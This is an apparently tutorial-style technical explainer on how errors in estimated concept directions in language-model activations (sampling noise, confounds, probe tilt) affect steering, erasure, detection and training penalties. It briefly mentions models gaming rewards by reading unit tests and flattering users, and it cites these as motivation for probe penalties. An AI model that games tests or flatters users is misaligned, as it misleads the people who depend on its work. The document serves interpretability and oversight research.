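# How errors in estimated concept directions undermine steering, erasure and training penalties

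## Concept directions and the interventions built on them

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that represents one concept, such as honesty, toxicity or positive sentiment. Researchers estimate it from examples, from a single pair of texts to a few thousand. They use it to measure how strongly a text expresses the concept, to push a language model towards or away from the concept, to delete the concept from the model's internal state, or to discourage the concept during training. All of these uses depend on the estimated vector pointing in the right direction.

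### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of steps called layers. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) summarises this process as two maps, one from a sequence of tokens to a sequence of vectors and one from those vectors to predictions of the next token. The vector at a given layer and token is called the activation, written *h* here. It typically has thousands of entries, so each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, called the activation space.

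A single entry of *h* rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. The linear representation hypothesis holds that the nameable things are directions in the space instead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis the form that most later work uses. Each feature of the input has its own direction $w_i$, and the activation is a weighted sum:

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

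Here $x_i$ is the amount of feature *i* in the text. These amounts can depend on the text in complicated ways (detecting sarcasm, for example, takes a lot of computation). Only the step from these amounts to the activation has to be linear.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than large language models. In word vectors from the early 2010s, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result near "queen", as if one fixed offset represented gender. The architecture of neural networks is another reason to expect roughly this structure. Each layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a neuron can detect a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction. A more complicated encoding would take several steps to decode.

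A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but models seem to represent far more concepts than that. They can do so because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition. Levine illustrates the resulting interference with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both present with strength 1, measuring the first along its own direction gives 1.31, with the extra 0.31 coming from the neighbour. So even a perfectly estimated direction picks up a little of other concepts, though much less in thousands of dimensions than in two.

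In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as an exception. They recommend limiting each claim to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. They also insist on separating two claims that researchers often conflate: that a linear readout can recover a feature from the activations, and that the model's later computation uses that feature.

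### Fitting a direction from examples

The $w_i$ don't come with the model, so an analyst has to estimate them. The analyst usually starts with a contrast set of positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which lack it or show its opposite. The analyst runs both through the model, records an activation for each example (often at the last token, or averaged over the text) and looks for the direction that separates the two groups.

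The simplest recipe is the difference in means. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples,

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_i h_i^{-}.$$

In a made-up model, activations have just two coordinates. The first measures how favourable a film review is and the second how opinionated it is. Two favourable reviews sit at (2, 3) and (4, 1), and two hostile ones at (−2, 1) and (−4, 3). The favourable pair averages (3, 2) and the hostile pair averages (−3, 2). Subtracting the hostile average from the favourable one gives (6, 0), which points purely along the favourable axis because both groups are equally opinionated on average.

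When the examples come in matched pairs, the same vector is the average of the paired differences. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common variants as Activation Addition, which uses the difference from a single pair of prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages the differences over many pairs.

A linear probe is a classifier. It turns an activation into a probability that the concept is present, and training adjusts its weights *w* and offset *b* until the probabilities match the labels $y_i$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative):

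$$\min_{w,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big], \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}}.$$

The concept direction is the probe's weight vector, *w*. Unlike the difference in means, a probe is trained to classify accurately, so *w* gives weight to any coordinate that improves classification.

The third recipe takes the paired differences $d_i = h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}$ and finds their first principal component, the unit vector along which they extend furthest:

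$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\; \sum_i (u\cdot d_i)^2.$$

Pairing the four reviews in the order given produces the differences (4, 2) and (8, −2). Their first principal component is roughly (0.99, −0.11), slightly off the horizontal because squaring gives the longer difference more weight. The formula scores *u* and −*u* equally, so the labels are still needed to determine which end means "favourable". On real contrast sets, the three recipes can produce directions that differ much more.

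Two numbers recur whenever people compare directions. The cosine of two vectors,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores length. The AUROC measures detection. Score every example by its dot product with the direction, $v\cdot h$. The AUROC is then the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one: 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares such methods, use it to grade concept detectors.

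### The target depends on the chosen opposite

An estimated concept direction is wrong to the extent that it differs from the target direction, which is the vector that the same method would return given unlimited examples differing only in the concept. The target depends partly on the model and partly on the choice of negative examples, which this definition leaves open.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, give a clean case. The sentence "This film is wonderful" is an example of positive sentiment. Its partner could be "This film is awful", or it could be "This film lasts two hours". The first comparison sets a judgement against the opposite judgement, and they call it bipolar. The second sets a judgement against the absence of one, and they call it unipolar. Writing $\mu_+$, $\mu_-$ and $\mu_0$ for the average activations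 of positive, negative and sentiment-free texts, the two directions are

$$\delta_{\text{bi}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \delta_{\text{uni}} = \mu_+ - \mu_0.$$

Suppose the two-coordinate model also contains two purely factual sentences at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which average (0, 0). Comparing favourable reviews with hostile ones gave the direction (6, 0). Comparing favourable reviews with factual sentences gives (3, 2), which mixes "favourable" with "opinionated". The cosine between the two directions is 0.83. Neither is a mistake, and more data would not bring them together. Both separate the favourable reviews from the hostile ones perfectly, so AUROC on that comparison is 1 for each and does not reveal the difference.

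Researchers vary considerably in what they contrast a concept with. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, allows negative examples that are either opposite to the concept or independent of it. Wu and colleagues use the model's ordinary answers to unrelated instructions as negatives and reuse them for every concept. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) subtracts the average over all the other concepts in a collection.

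Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, object to computing a concept's vector against the average of many others. A vector for "calm" computed this way will mostly point from unpleasant to pleasant, because most of the other emotions are unpleasant. Its meaning will also change whenever someone edits the list of emotions. They therefore pair every concept with an antagonist (calm with anxious) and assign a direction to the pair rather than to the single word. This is good practice when a concept has a clear opposite, but it is hard to name one for a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

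The analyst also chooses how to define the positive class. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were poor at distinguishing black pieces from white ones but easily distinguished "my piece" from "your piece". An analyst who probed only for colour could have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

### Steering, erasure and probe penalties

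Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha v.$$

A positive α pushes towards the concept and a negative α pushes away from it. The analyst picks a layer and some token positions, often every token of the answer, and usually sets α relative to the typical length of an activation at that layer. In the toy model, steering with the unit vector *v* = (1, 0) and α = 4 moves the hostile review from (−2, 1) to (2, 1), which makes it favourable and leaves it exactly as opinionated. Steering by the same amount along the favourable-against-factual direction would move it to about (1.3, 3.2), making it more favourable than before but also far more opinionated.

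Steering is attractive because it changes a model's behaviour at runtime without retraining, so a developer can turn it on, turn it off or reverse it. It also provides a way to test the vector. If adding a supposed honesty vector makes a model more honest, that is evidence that the vector is related to how the model represents honesty internally.

Erasure removes the concept's coordinate. For a unit vector *v*,

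$$h \;\rightarrow\; (I - vv^{\top})h \;=\; h - (v\cdot h)\,v.$$

After this step every activation scores exactly zero along *v*, whatever it scored before. Apply it with *v* = (1, 0) to the four reviews, and the favourable ones land on (0, 3) and (0, 1) while the hostile ones land on (0, 1) and (0, 3). The two groups now coincide and no classifier of any kind can separate them. (Real data are rarely so obliging, which is one reason for refinements such as LEACE, which equalises the group averages while disturbing the activations as little as possible.)

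An early use of erasure was to remove gender and other social biases from word vectors, and *ConceptBasis* (2026) notes that the same kind of projection was later used to debias models that combine images and text. Erasure can also test what a model relies on. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that screens résumés, where deleting the gender coordinate should not change an applicant's score. This test is valid only if the deletion changes gender and nothing else about the résumé.

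A probe penalty brings the direction into training. To the ordinary training loss it adds a term that grows when activations score high on the concept:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\cdot\text{score}(h),$$

where λ ≥ 0 sets how much the penalty counts, and the score might be $v\cdot h$ or the output of a linear probe. Where training maximises a reward instead, the term changes sign. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, define a new reward as the old one minus λ times a probe's score for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

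Penalising a concept direction during training is meant to fill a gap in ordinary training signals. Human raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward learned from their ratings can favour flattery. More generally, Fel and colleagues note that a model that solves a programming task may earn the same reward as one that passes by reading the unit tests. If the model's activations differ between the two cases, a penalty on the right direction can make training favour the intended behaviour. Unlike steering and erasure, which change only activations, a penalty changes the model's weights, so any error in the direction becomes part of what the model learns.

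### Where the errors come from

The weighted sum behind the linear hypothesis shows how a difference in means goes wrong. Substitute it into the formula for the two averages and the result is

$$v = \sum_j \Delta_j\, w_j,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the gap between the average amount of feature *j* in the positive examples and in the negative ones. The analyst wants a single term of this sum, the one for the concept. Every other feature with a non-zero gap comes along with it.

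Some of those gaps are sampling error. With eight texts on each side, the positive ones may happen to be a little longer, or to mention dogs more often. If the examples are drawn independently, the typical size of such a gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the examples halves it.

Other gaps are built into the way the examples are constructed, so collecting more examples does not shrink them. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that texts written separately for each concept can differ in topic, register and narrative as well as in the concept itself. Whether such a feature is a confound depends on what the analyst wants the direction to capture. For example, "opinionated" is a confound if the analyst wants to distinguish favourable texts from hostile ones, but it is part of the target concept if the analyst wants to distinguish texts that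 express a judgement from texts that express none.

The remaining source of error would persist even with an unlimited, perfectly matched contrast set, because a direction can detect a concept without controlling it. Activations may contain a by-product of the concept that a readout can use but later layers ignore. Fel and colleagues point out that a probe's direction may differ from the one along which activations change with the concept, because the probe's direction classifies better. Gangloff distinguishes a *reading vector*, the concept vector computed from texts about the concept, from a *writing vector*, the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. The two need not be the same. A direction that only detects the concept is enough for monitoring, but steering along it will have little effect if later layers ignore it.

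## Sampling error: how many examples a stable direction needs

In the two-coordinate film-review model, an analyst with only the first favourable review and the first hostile one would get a difference of (4, 2), which is 27° off the direction from all four reviews. The other two reviews give (8, −2), which is 14° off on the other side, and averaging the two differences cancels the errors exactly. Errors from real texts don't cancel exactly, but the size of the remaining error follows a simple formula.

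### The error of a difference in means

Suppose a contrast set has no confounds, so that the true difference between the two groups' average activations, δ, points along the target direction. The analyst draws *n* positive and *n* negative examples independently. Within each group, the activations scatter around their average with covariance matrix Σ. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, which equals the average squared distance between an example and its group's average. Averaging *n* examples divides this squared distance by *n*, and subtracting one average from the other adds the two errors together. The estimate is therefore

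$$v = \delta + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

Only the size of the error relative to the true difference affects the angle, so it helps to define

$$r = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2} = \frac{r}{n}.$$

The constant *r* is a noise-to-signal ratio measured in examples. With *n* = *r* examples per side, the error is as long as the true difference.

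If the activations vary in many dimensions, ε is almost perpendicular to δ, because a random vector has only a small component along any one direction. Its length also stays close to the typical value. So δ and ε form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle with *v* as the hypotenuse, and

$$\cos(v,\delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r/n}}.$$

A second estimate, *v*′, from fresh examples contains the same δ and an unrelated error. The dot product of the two estimates is about ‖δ‖², and each has length ‖δ‖√(1 + *r*/*n*), which gives

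$$\cos(v,v') \approx \frac{1}{1+r/n}.$$

The cosine between two independent estimates is thus the square of each one's cosine to the target. We can't observe the target, but we can fit two vectors on separate data and take the square root of their cosine. If their cosine is 0.81, each has a cosine of about 0.9 to the target. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relationship for ridge-regularised logistic probes in an idealised Gaussian model, so it isn't specific to the difference in means.

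When the two estimates come from halves of one dataset, the vector from the whole dataset is more accurate than either. If the split-half cosine is *c*, doubling *n* in the formulas gives a cosine of √(2*c*/(1 + *c*)) between the full-data vector and the target. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most of its vectors, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for the emotion and spatial image vectors of two models. The angle between the full-data vector and the target is about 13° for a split-half cosine of 0.91 and 38° for 0.45.

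### A check on 1,036 concept pairs

The best data for checking these formulas come from Scherbakov and colleagues, who had two language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 concept-antagonist pairs, in five languages and ten genres. They then fitted vectors from different numbers of stories on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. With 8 stories per side, the median AUROC on held-out stories was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors fitted from independent sets of stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC rose to between 0.985 and 0.997 and the cosine similarity to between 0.91 and 0.93.

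The middle of the range at 8 stories is 0.43. Setting 1/(1 + *r*/8) equal to 0.43 gives *r* ≈ 10.6, and that one number fixes the rest of the curve:

| Stories per side | Cosine to the target | Angle to the target | Cosine between independent estimates | Result of Scherbakov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 73° | 0.09 | |
| 8 | 0.66 | 49° | 0.43 (the fit) | 0.39–0.47 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 30° | 0.75 | |
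| 128 | 0.96 | 16° | 0.92 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 8° | 0.98 | 0.994–0.995 |

The prediction at 128 stories falls inside the measured range. Fitting *r* separately to 0.39 and 0.47 gives predictions of 0.91 and 0.93, which also match the width of that range.

The prediction at 500 is too low. An error of 0.015 in a cosine looks trivial, but agreement of 0.994 to 0.995 between halves of 500 implies an *r* of only 2.5 to 3.0, about a quarter of the fitted value. The cause is probably a difference in how Scherbakov and colleagues sampled. For the curve from 8 to 128 stories, they drew the two sides independently. For the halves, they kept each story together with its partner, which has the same premise, language and genre. Whatever the partners share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If partners share a fraction *s* of the story-to-story variance, the noise-to-signal ratio falls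 to

$$r_{\text{paired}} = (1-s)\,r.$$

To reduce 10.6 to about 2.8, *s* must be about three quarters, which is plausible for stories that differ in language and genre as well as plot. The agreement between quarters of the data, with 250 matched pairs each, also supports this explanation. It was 0.988 to 0.990, which again implies an *r* of 2.5 to 3.0.

Matching therefore did as much for these vectors as nearly four times as many stories. Rearranging the formula gives the number of examples per side for any desired cosine *c* to the target:

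$$n = r\,\frac{c^2}{1-c^2}.$$

Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 98 stories per side with independent sampling and 26 with matched pairs. Reaching 0.99 takes about 520 and 140, respectively. Raising the cosine from 0.95 to 0.99 always takes about five times as much data.

### Why classification succeeds before the direction settles

A vector 49° from its target can still separate held-out stories with an AUROC around 0.9, because AUROC depends on how far apart the two groups' average scores are, measured in standard deviations of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed and the averages are *s* standard deviations apart, AUROC is Φ(*s*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

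Suppose a model's activations vary equally in 50 directions, with standard deviation 1 in each, and not at all in any other, and the true difference between the groups has length 3.07. Then tr(Σ) is 50 and *r* = 2 × 50/3.07² ≈ 10.6, the same as for the independently sampled stories. Along the target direction, the groups' average scores differ by 3.07 and the AUROC is 0.985. An 8-example estimate has a cosine of 0.66 to the target, so the gap between the average scores shrinks to about 2.01. The scores still have standard deviation 1, because the activations vary equally in every relevant direction, so the AUROC falls to Φ(2.01/√2), or about 0.92.

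So AUROC can drop by only six or seven points even when most of the direction is wrong. The erroneous component adds noise to every score but doesn't favour either group. The error does more harm when steering with the same vector, because it makes up 57% of the vector's squared length and steering adds all of that error to the activation.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. One measure of this is the effective dimension, *D* = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), which equals 50 in the example and falls when a few directions account for most of the variance. The separation along an *n*-example estimate, *s*ₙ, then follows

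$$\frac{1}{s_n^2} \approx \frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{r^2}{2Dn}.$$

Lowering *D* from 50 to 12 while keeping *r* and *s* the same reduces the AUROC at 8 examples from 0.92 to about 0.80. At the lower *D*, the estimate's error falls mostly along the few directions in which held-out examples also vary most. This may be why AUROC at 8 stories differed so much between models whose vectors were similarly unstable.

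Classification keeps improving for a while as stories are added. Scherbakov and colleagues found the smallest number of stories needed to bring a pair within 0.005 of its AUROC with 128 stories. The median was 64 for two of the models and 128 for the third. But a developer who saw an AUROC of 0.92 with 8 examples could easily conclude that the vector was nearly finished.

Accuracy on the training examples is even weaker evidence that a direction is correct. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) fitted linear probes to 4,096-dimensional activations from 48 prompts, half of them about topics that are politically sensitive in China. The probes reached 100% training accuracy, but so did probes fitted to randomly shuffled labels. With so many more dimensions than examples, some direction separates the prompts however they are labelled. On held-out prompts, accuracy fell to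 about 50% for the shuffled labels, while the real labels gave 73% to 100% across eight models. Held-out accuracy can therefore rule out pure chance, but it can't establish that the direction is correct.

Probe directions can also be unstable because many weight vectors classify almost equally well. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that several probes for maze tasks in small puzzle-solving networks were 78% to 85% accurate, but their directions were unstable between training runs on different puzzles. Even the directions it counts as stable had cosine similarities of only 0.47 to 0.79. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) likewise found that a probe's weights changed with the training questions, while the difference in means remained stable.

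### Some concepts need far more examples than others

The value of 10.6 is typical for one collection of stories, and *r* varies a lot between concepts. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, pairs about leadership styles converged quickly in every model, while pairs about classical moral dilemmas and about honour and shame converged slowly. Unfortunately, three pairs that safety researchers particularly care about were among the slowest 5% in every model: truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, and goal alignment against goal misgeneralisation.

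The slow pairs were mostly those whose two sides used similar words. Similarity of word frequencies alone, computed without running any model, separated the 52 slowest pairs from the 52 fastest almost perfectly. An honest character and a liar, for example, may appear in nearly the same story, so the difference δ in the formula is small compared with the variation among stories. A small pilot also helps to identify slow pairs. The AUROC of a vector from 8 stories per side had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with how well that pair's vectors agreed at larger sample sizes.

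Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured convergence on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 matched pairs in Llama 2-7B-Chat, then drew 25 random subsets at each of several sizes and compared their vectors with the reference. For most sets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and Braun concluded that about 150 pairs were enough for most of them.

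These figures are somewhat flattering, because every subset is also part of the reference. Allowing for the overlap, the expected cosine is

$$\cos(v_n, v_{500}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1+r/500}{1+r/n}}.$$

A dataset that just reaches a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs has an *r* of about 31. Its 100-pair vector has a cosine of 0.87 to the target, and two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of only 0.76 to each other. At 150 pairs, a cosine of 0.95 to the reference corresponds to 0.86 between vectors from separate sets. Most datasets did better, but those that converged more slowly were much noisier than the matched stories, for which *r* was about 2.8. One likely reason is that Braun recorded each activation at a single answer token, whereas Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over nearly the whole story, which removes much of the word-to-word variation.

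Braun also found that the curves rose faster for the datasets on which steering worked better, and that individual pair differences in those datasets pointed more consistently along the final vector. A small *r* would produce both results, since a single pair's difference has a cosine of roughly 1/√(1 + *r*) to the target. More data would probably not help much on the datasets where steering worked badly, because Braun steered with vectors from 250 pairs, and even at an *r* of 31 such a vector has a cosine of 0.94 to its target.

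### What counts as an independent example

The formulas assume that examples are independent. Many datasets contain groups of related examples, and then the number of groups can matter more than the number of examples. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) fitted emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. When the directions came from separate halves of the speakers, the agreement between the two "angry" directions was only 0.65, compared with 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". For "happy", the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. Changing the speakers moved these directions almost as much as changing the emotion. More recordings from the same ten people would reduce the variation between recordings but not the variation between voices, so the *n* to use in the formulas is closer to five per half than to the number of audio clips.

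Estimating directions from overlapping sets of examples also makes them look more stable than they are. Gao and colleagues tested stability by repeatedly dropping a random 20% of the training data, refitting, and comparing the resulting vectors. Any two of the remaining subsets share about 80% of their examples. Even with meaningless labels, two difference-in-means vectors computed from such subsets would have a similarity of about 0.8, because they share much of the same sampling error. The median scores in the study, averaged over layers, were 0.81 for a probe with a fixed amount of regularisation and 0.90 for one with tuned regularisation. These scores are useful for comparing methods, but their baseline is probably much nearer 0.8 than 0.

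In work on image classifiers, concept directions are usually called concept activation vectors. The usual method contrasts a small set of images of a concept, such as stripes, with *N* random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of the resulting vector falls in proportion to 1/*N*, for both logistic probes and the difference in means. They confirmed this with 10 to 300 random examples on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. For a stable vector, they recommend the difference in means with as many random examples as computing time allows, since that method gave the lowest variance for any given computing time.

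However, their theorem keeps the concept images fixed and lets only the random ones vary. With *m* concept examples and equal covariances, the full squared error is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{m} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{N},$$

and increasing *N* shrinks only the second term. A typical concept in the image collection that they used has about 50 examples. Adding unlimited random images to those 50 reduces the error only to that of a balanced set with 100 examples on each side. Meanwhile the vectors from repeated runs agree ever more closely, because they all contain the same 50 concept images and the same error from them. To measure the whole sampling error, an analyst has to redraw both sides.

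### Stable vectors can still give unstable scores

Conclusions drawn from a concept vector can stay unstable even when the vector itself has nearly settled. The standard use of concept activation vectors is a test called TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the analyst computes a sensitivity for each of many zebra images, which is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves along the stripes vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of images with a positive sensitivity. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most settings the variance of this score stopped falling as *N* grew, even though the vector kept getting more precise.

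Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the problem to counting the signs of sensitivities. Suppose the estimated sensitivity for one image is normally distributed around its true value μ with variance σ²/*N*, where *N* is the number of examples. The estimate is then positive with probability Φ(√*N* μ/σ). For a weak influence with μ/σ = 0.1, this probability is 62% with 10 examples, 84% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000, so enough data makes the sign reliable. For a neutral concept, with μ = 0, the estimate gets closer to zero as *N* grows, but the probability stays at 50%.

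As a remedy, Wenkmann and Garreau would divide the random examples among several runs and average the scores. Schnoor and colleagues object that this makes each vector noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. They would instead fit one vector on all the data and replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, Φ(α*S*), where *S* is the sensitivity and α controls how sharply the vote changes around zero. One choice of α gives the same average result as the split runs with no larger variance, at least under their Gaussian model. Another, α = √*N*/σ, makes the vote equal the probability that the concept's true influence is positive.

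The smooth vote seems the better use of a fixed budget, though it requires a good estimate of the vector's covariance. Some scores still don't converge. For an exactly neutral concept, the calibrated probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 however large *N* is, with a variance of 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the coin flip. Any yes-or-no rule that compares a projection with a threshold is similarly unstable for cases close to the threshold.

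### Confounds can speed up convergence

A confound changes the vector that an estimate converges to, and it can also make the estimate converge with fewer examples. Suppose a confound adds a gap that is as long as the concept's own gap and perpendicular to it, without adding any scatter. Then ‖δ‖² doubles and *r* halves. Split halves agree better than they would without the confound, but they converge to a vector 45° from the target. Two language models wrote the stories used by Scherbakov and colleagues. Vectors from random halves of the stories agreed at 0.994 or better, but the vectors from each model's stories agreed at only about 0.87, a difference far too large to be explained by the number of stories.

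## Confounds: what else a contrast set measures

Suppose an analyst estimates an honesty direction from a language model's honest and dishonest answers, and the dishonest answers are longer because they include invented detail. Length is then a confound, and the difference in mean activations will point partly towards short answers.

### The bias in a difference in means

In the weighted sum of feature directions that makes up a difference in means, let each Δ now stand only for the gap that would remain with unlimited examples, and let every direction have length 1. Separating the concept's term, $\Delta_c w_c$, from the others gives

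$$v = \Delta_c w_c + \sum_{j\neq c}\Delta_j w_j + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the sampling error and the sum in the middle is the bias. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the angle depends on the combined size of the confounds relative to the concept:

$$b = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{j\neq c}\Delta_j^2}}{|\Delta_c|}, \qquad \cos(v,w_c)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2+r/n}}.$$

The sampling term *r*/*n* is the same as before, except that *r* now measures the noise relative to the concept's part of the difference alone. Adding examples shrinks *r*/*n* but doesn't change *b*.

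In a made-up model, going from a lie to an honest answer moves the activation 2 units along the honesty direction, and each extra token moves it 0.06 units along a perpendicular length direction. The honest answers average 30 tokens and the lies 55. The gap in length is −25 tokens, or −1.5 units, so

$$v = 2\,w_{\text{honesty}} - 1.5\,w_{\text{length}}.$$

This vector has length 2.5 and a cosine of 2/2.5 = 0.8 to the honesty direction, so the angle between them is 37°. With *r* = 10.6, the value fitted to the story data, the expected angle is 54° with 8 examples per side and 39° with 128. Unlimited data would reduce it by only another 2°, to 37°.

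Held-out examples from the same source make this direction look better than the correct one. If scores in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the AUROCs are:

| Test answers | Pure honesty direction | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers 25 tokens shorter, as in the contrast set | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Same length | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Honest answers 50 tokens longer | 0.92 | 0.44 |

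An analyst who picks the direction with the higher held-out AUROC will pick the wrong one, because length does help identify lies in this collection. In the last row, the confound outweighs the concept, so the direction ranks lies above honest answers slightly more than half the time. An AUROC below 0.5 on new data is therefore a common sign that a confound's relationship with the concept has reversed.

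Sometimes a confound supplies nearly the whole vector. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors built by contrasting items that a model got right with items that it got wrong, in a task of deciding whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. On the contradiction items, the models were right almost exactly when they answered "contradiction" and wrong when they answered "entailment". The vector was therefore approximately the difference between the average activations for the two answers, rather than a direction for correct reasoning. The same will happen in any two-way classification task where a model's mistakes fall mostly in one class.

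### Why a probe uses a feature it does not need

Giving both sides the same average length would remove length from a difference in means, but might not remove it from a linear probe. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe often won't ignore length, even if honesty alone would classify every example correctly.

Their Lemma 3.1 is about maximum-margin probes. Such a probe places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The distance to them is the margin, and the nearest examples are the margin points. The lemma assumes that:

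- The model is frozen, its activations are centred on zero, and each activation splits into separate coordinates $h = (h_c, h_o)$. The coordinates $h_c$ change when the concept changes, and the coordinates $h_o$ belong to other features.
- A linear classifier that uses only $h_c$ can label every training example correctly.
- At the margin points of the best classifier of that kind, some direction within $h_o$ also separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

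Under these assumptions, a maximum-margin probe trained on the whole activation gives non-zero weight to $h_o$. The third assumption applies only to the margin points, so the other feature may be useless, or even misleading, on all remaining examples.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with gender as the concept and profession as the other feature. Four made-up biographies show the effect on a plane with gender on the horizontal axis (women to the right) and profession on the vertical axis (nurses at the top, surgeons at the bottom). The biographies of a female nurse at (1, 0.5) and a male surgeon at (−1, −0.5) barely indicate gender, while those of a female surgeon at (3, −0.5) and a male nurse at (−3, 0.5) indicate it strongly. Profession is balanced, and the difference in means between women and men is (4, 0), exactly the gender direction.

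A vertical boundary through the origin also separates the women from the men, with a margin of 1. Its nearest points are the female nurse at the upper right and the male surgeon at the lower left. Tilting the top of the line to the left moves it away from both and closer to the other two points, which started farther away. The margin is largest, at 1.12, when the line has turned by 27°. The probe's direction turns by the same angle, so it now points partly towards the nurses.

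The margin grows because tilting costs less than it gains. Let *M* be the original margin and β the distance by which a margin point lies on the helpful side of the other feature. After a tilt of θ, the point's distance from the boundary is

$$M\cos\theta + \beta\sin\theta \;\approx\; M\Big(1-\frac{\theta^2}{2}\Big) + \beta\theta.$$

The loss is proportional to θ² and the gain to θ, so a small enough tilt always helps. In the example, a tilt of 0.1 radians, about 6°, loses 0.005 and gains 0.05. The remaining examples start farther from the boundary, so a small tilt can't bring any of them inside the old margin. Kumar and colleagues show that the third assumption is also necessary when the concept has only one coordinate. Without that assumption, the probe doesn't use the other features.

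The third assumption is easy to satisfy in a large model, because some direction within $h_o$ will usually separate a few dozen margin points however they are labeled, as happened with Frank's shuffled labels. Some of the resulting tilt in the probe is sampling error, because a fresh set of examples would tilt it another way. The tilt becomes a persistent bias when the borderline examples show the same correlation in each new set.

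The lemma is also relevant to ordinary logistic probes because, under mild conditions, they converge to the maximum-margin solution on perfectly separable data if training continues indefinitely. Regularisation keeps them from reaching it, but examples near the boundary still dominate their loss. Kumar and colleagues also show that this tilt can damage other features when a developer erases the probe's direction or trains against it.

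### Truth probes that track something else

In simple factual statements, truth can be confounded with the association between terms. "Paris is in France" is true and links two closely associated names, while "Paris is in Japan" is false and links two that are not. Adding "not" to each sentence reverses its truth but leaves the association unchanged. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on affirmative statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. The early-layer probes were probably detecting the association rather than truth.

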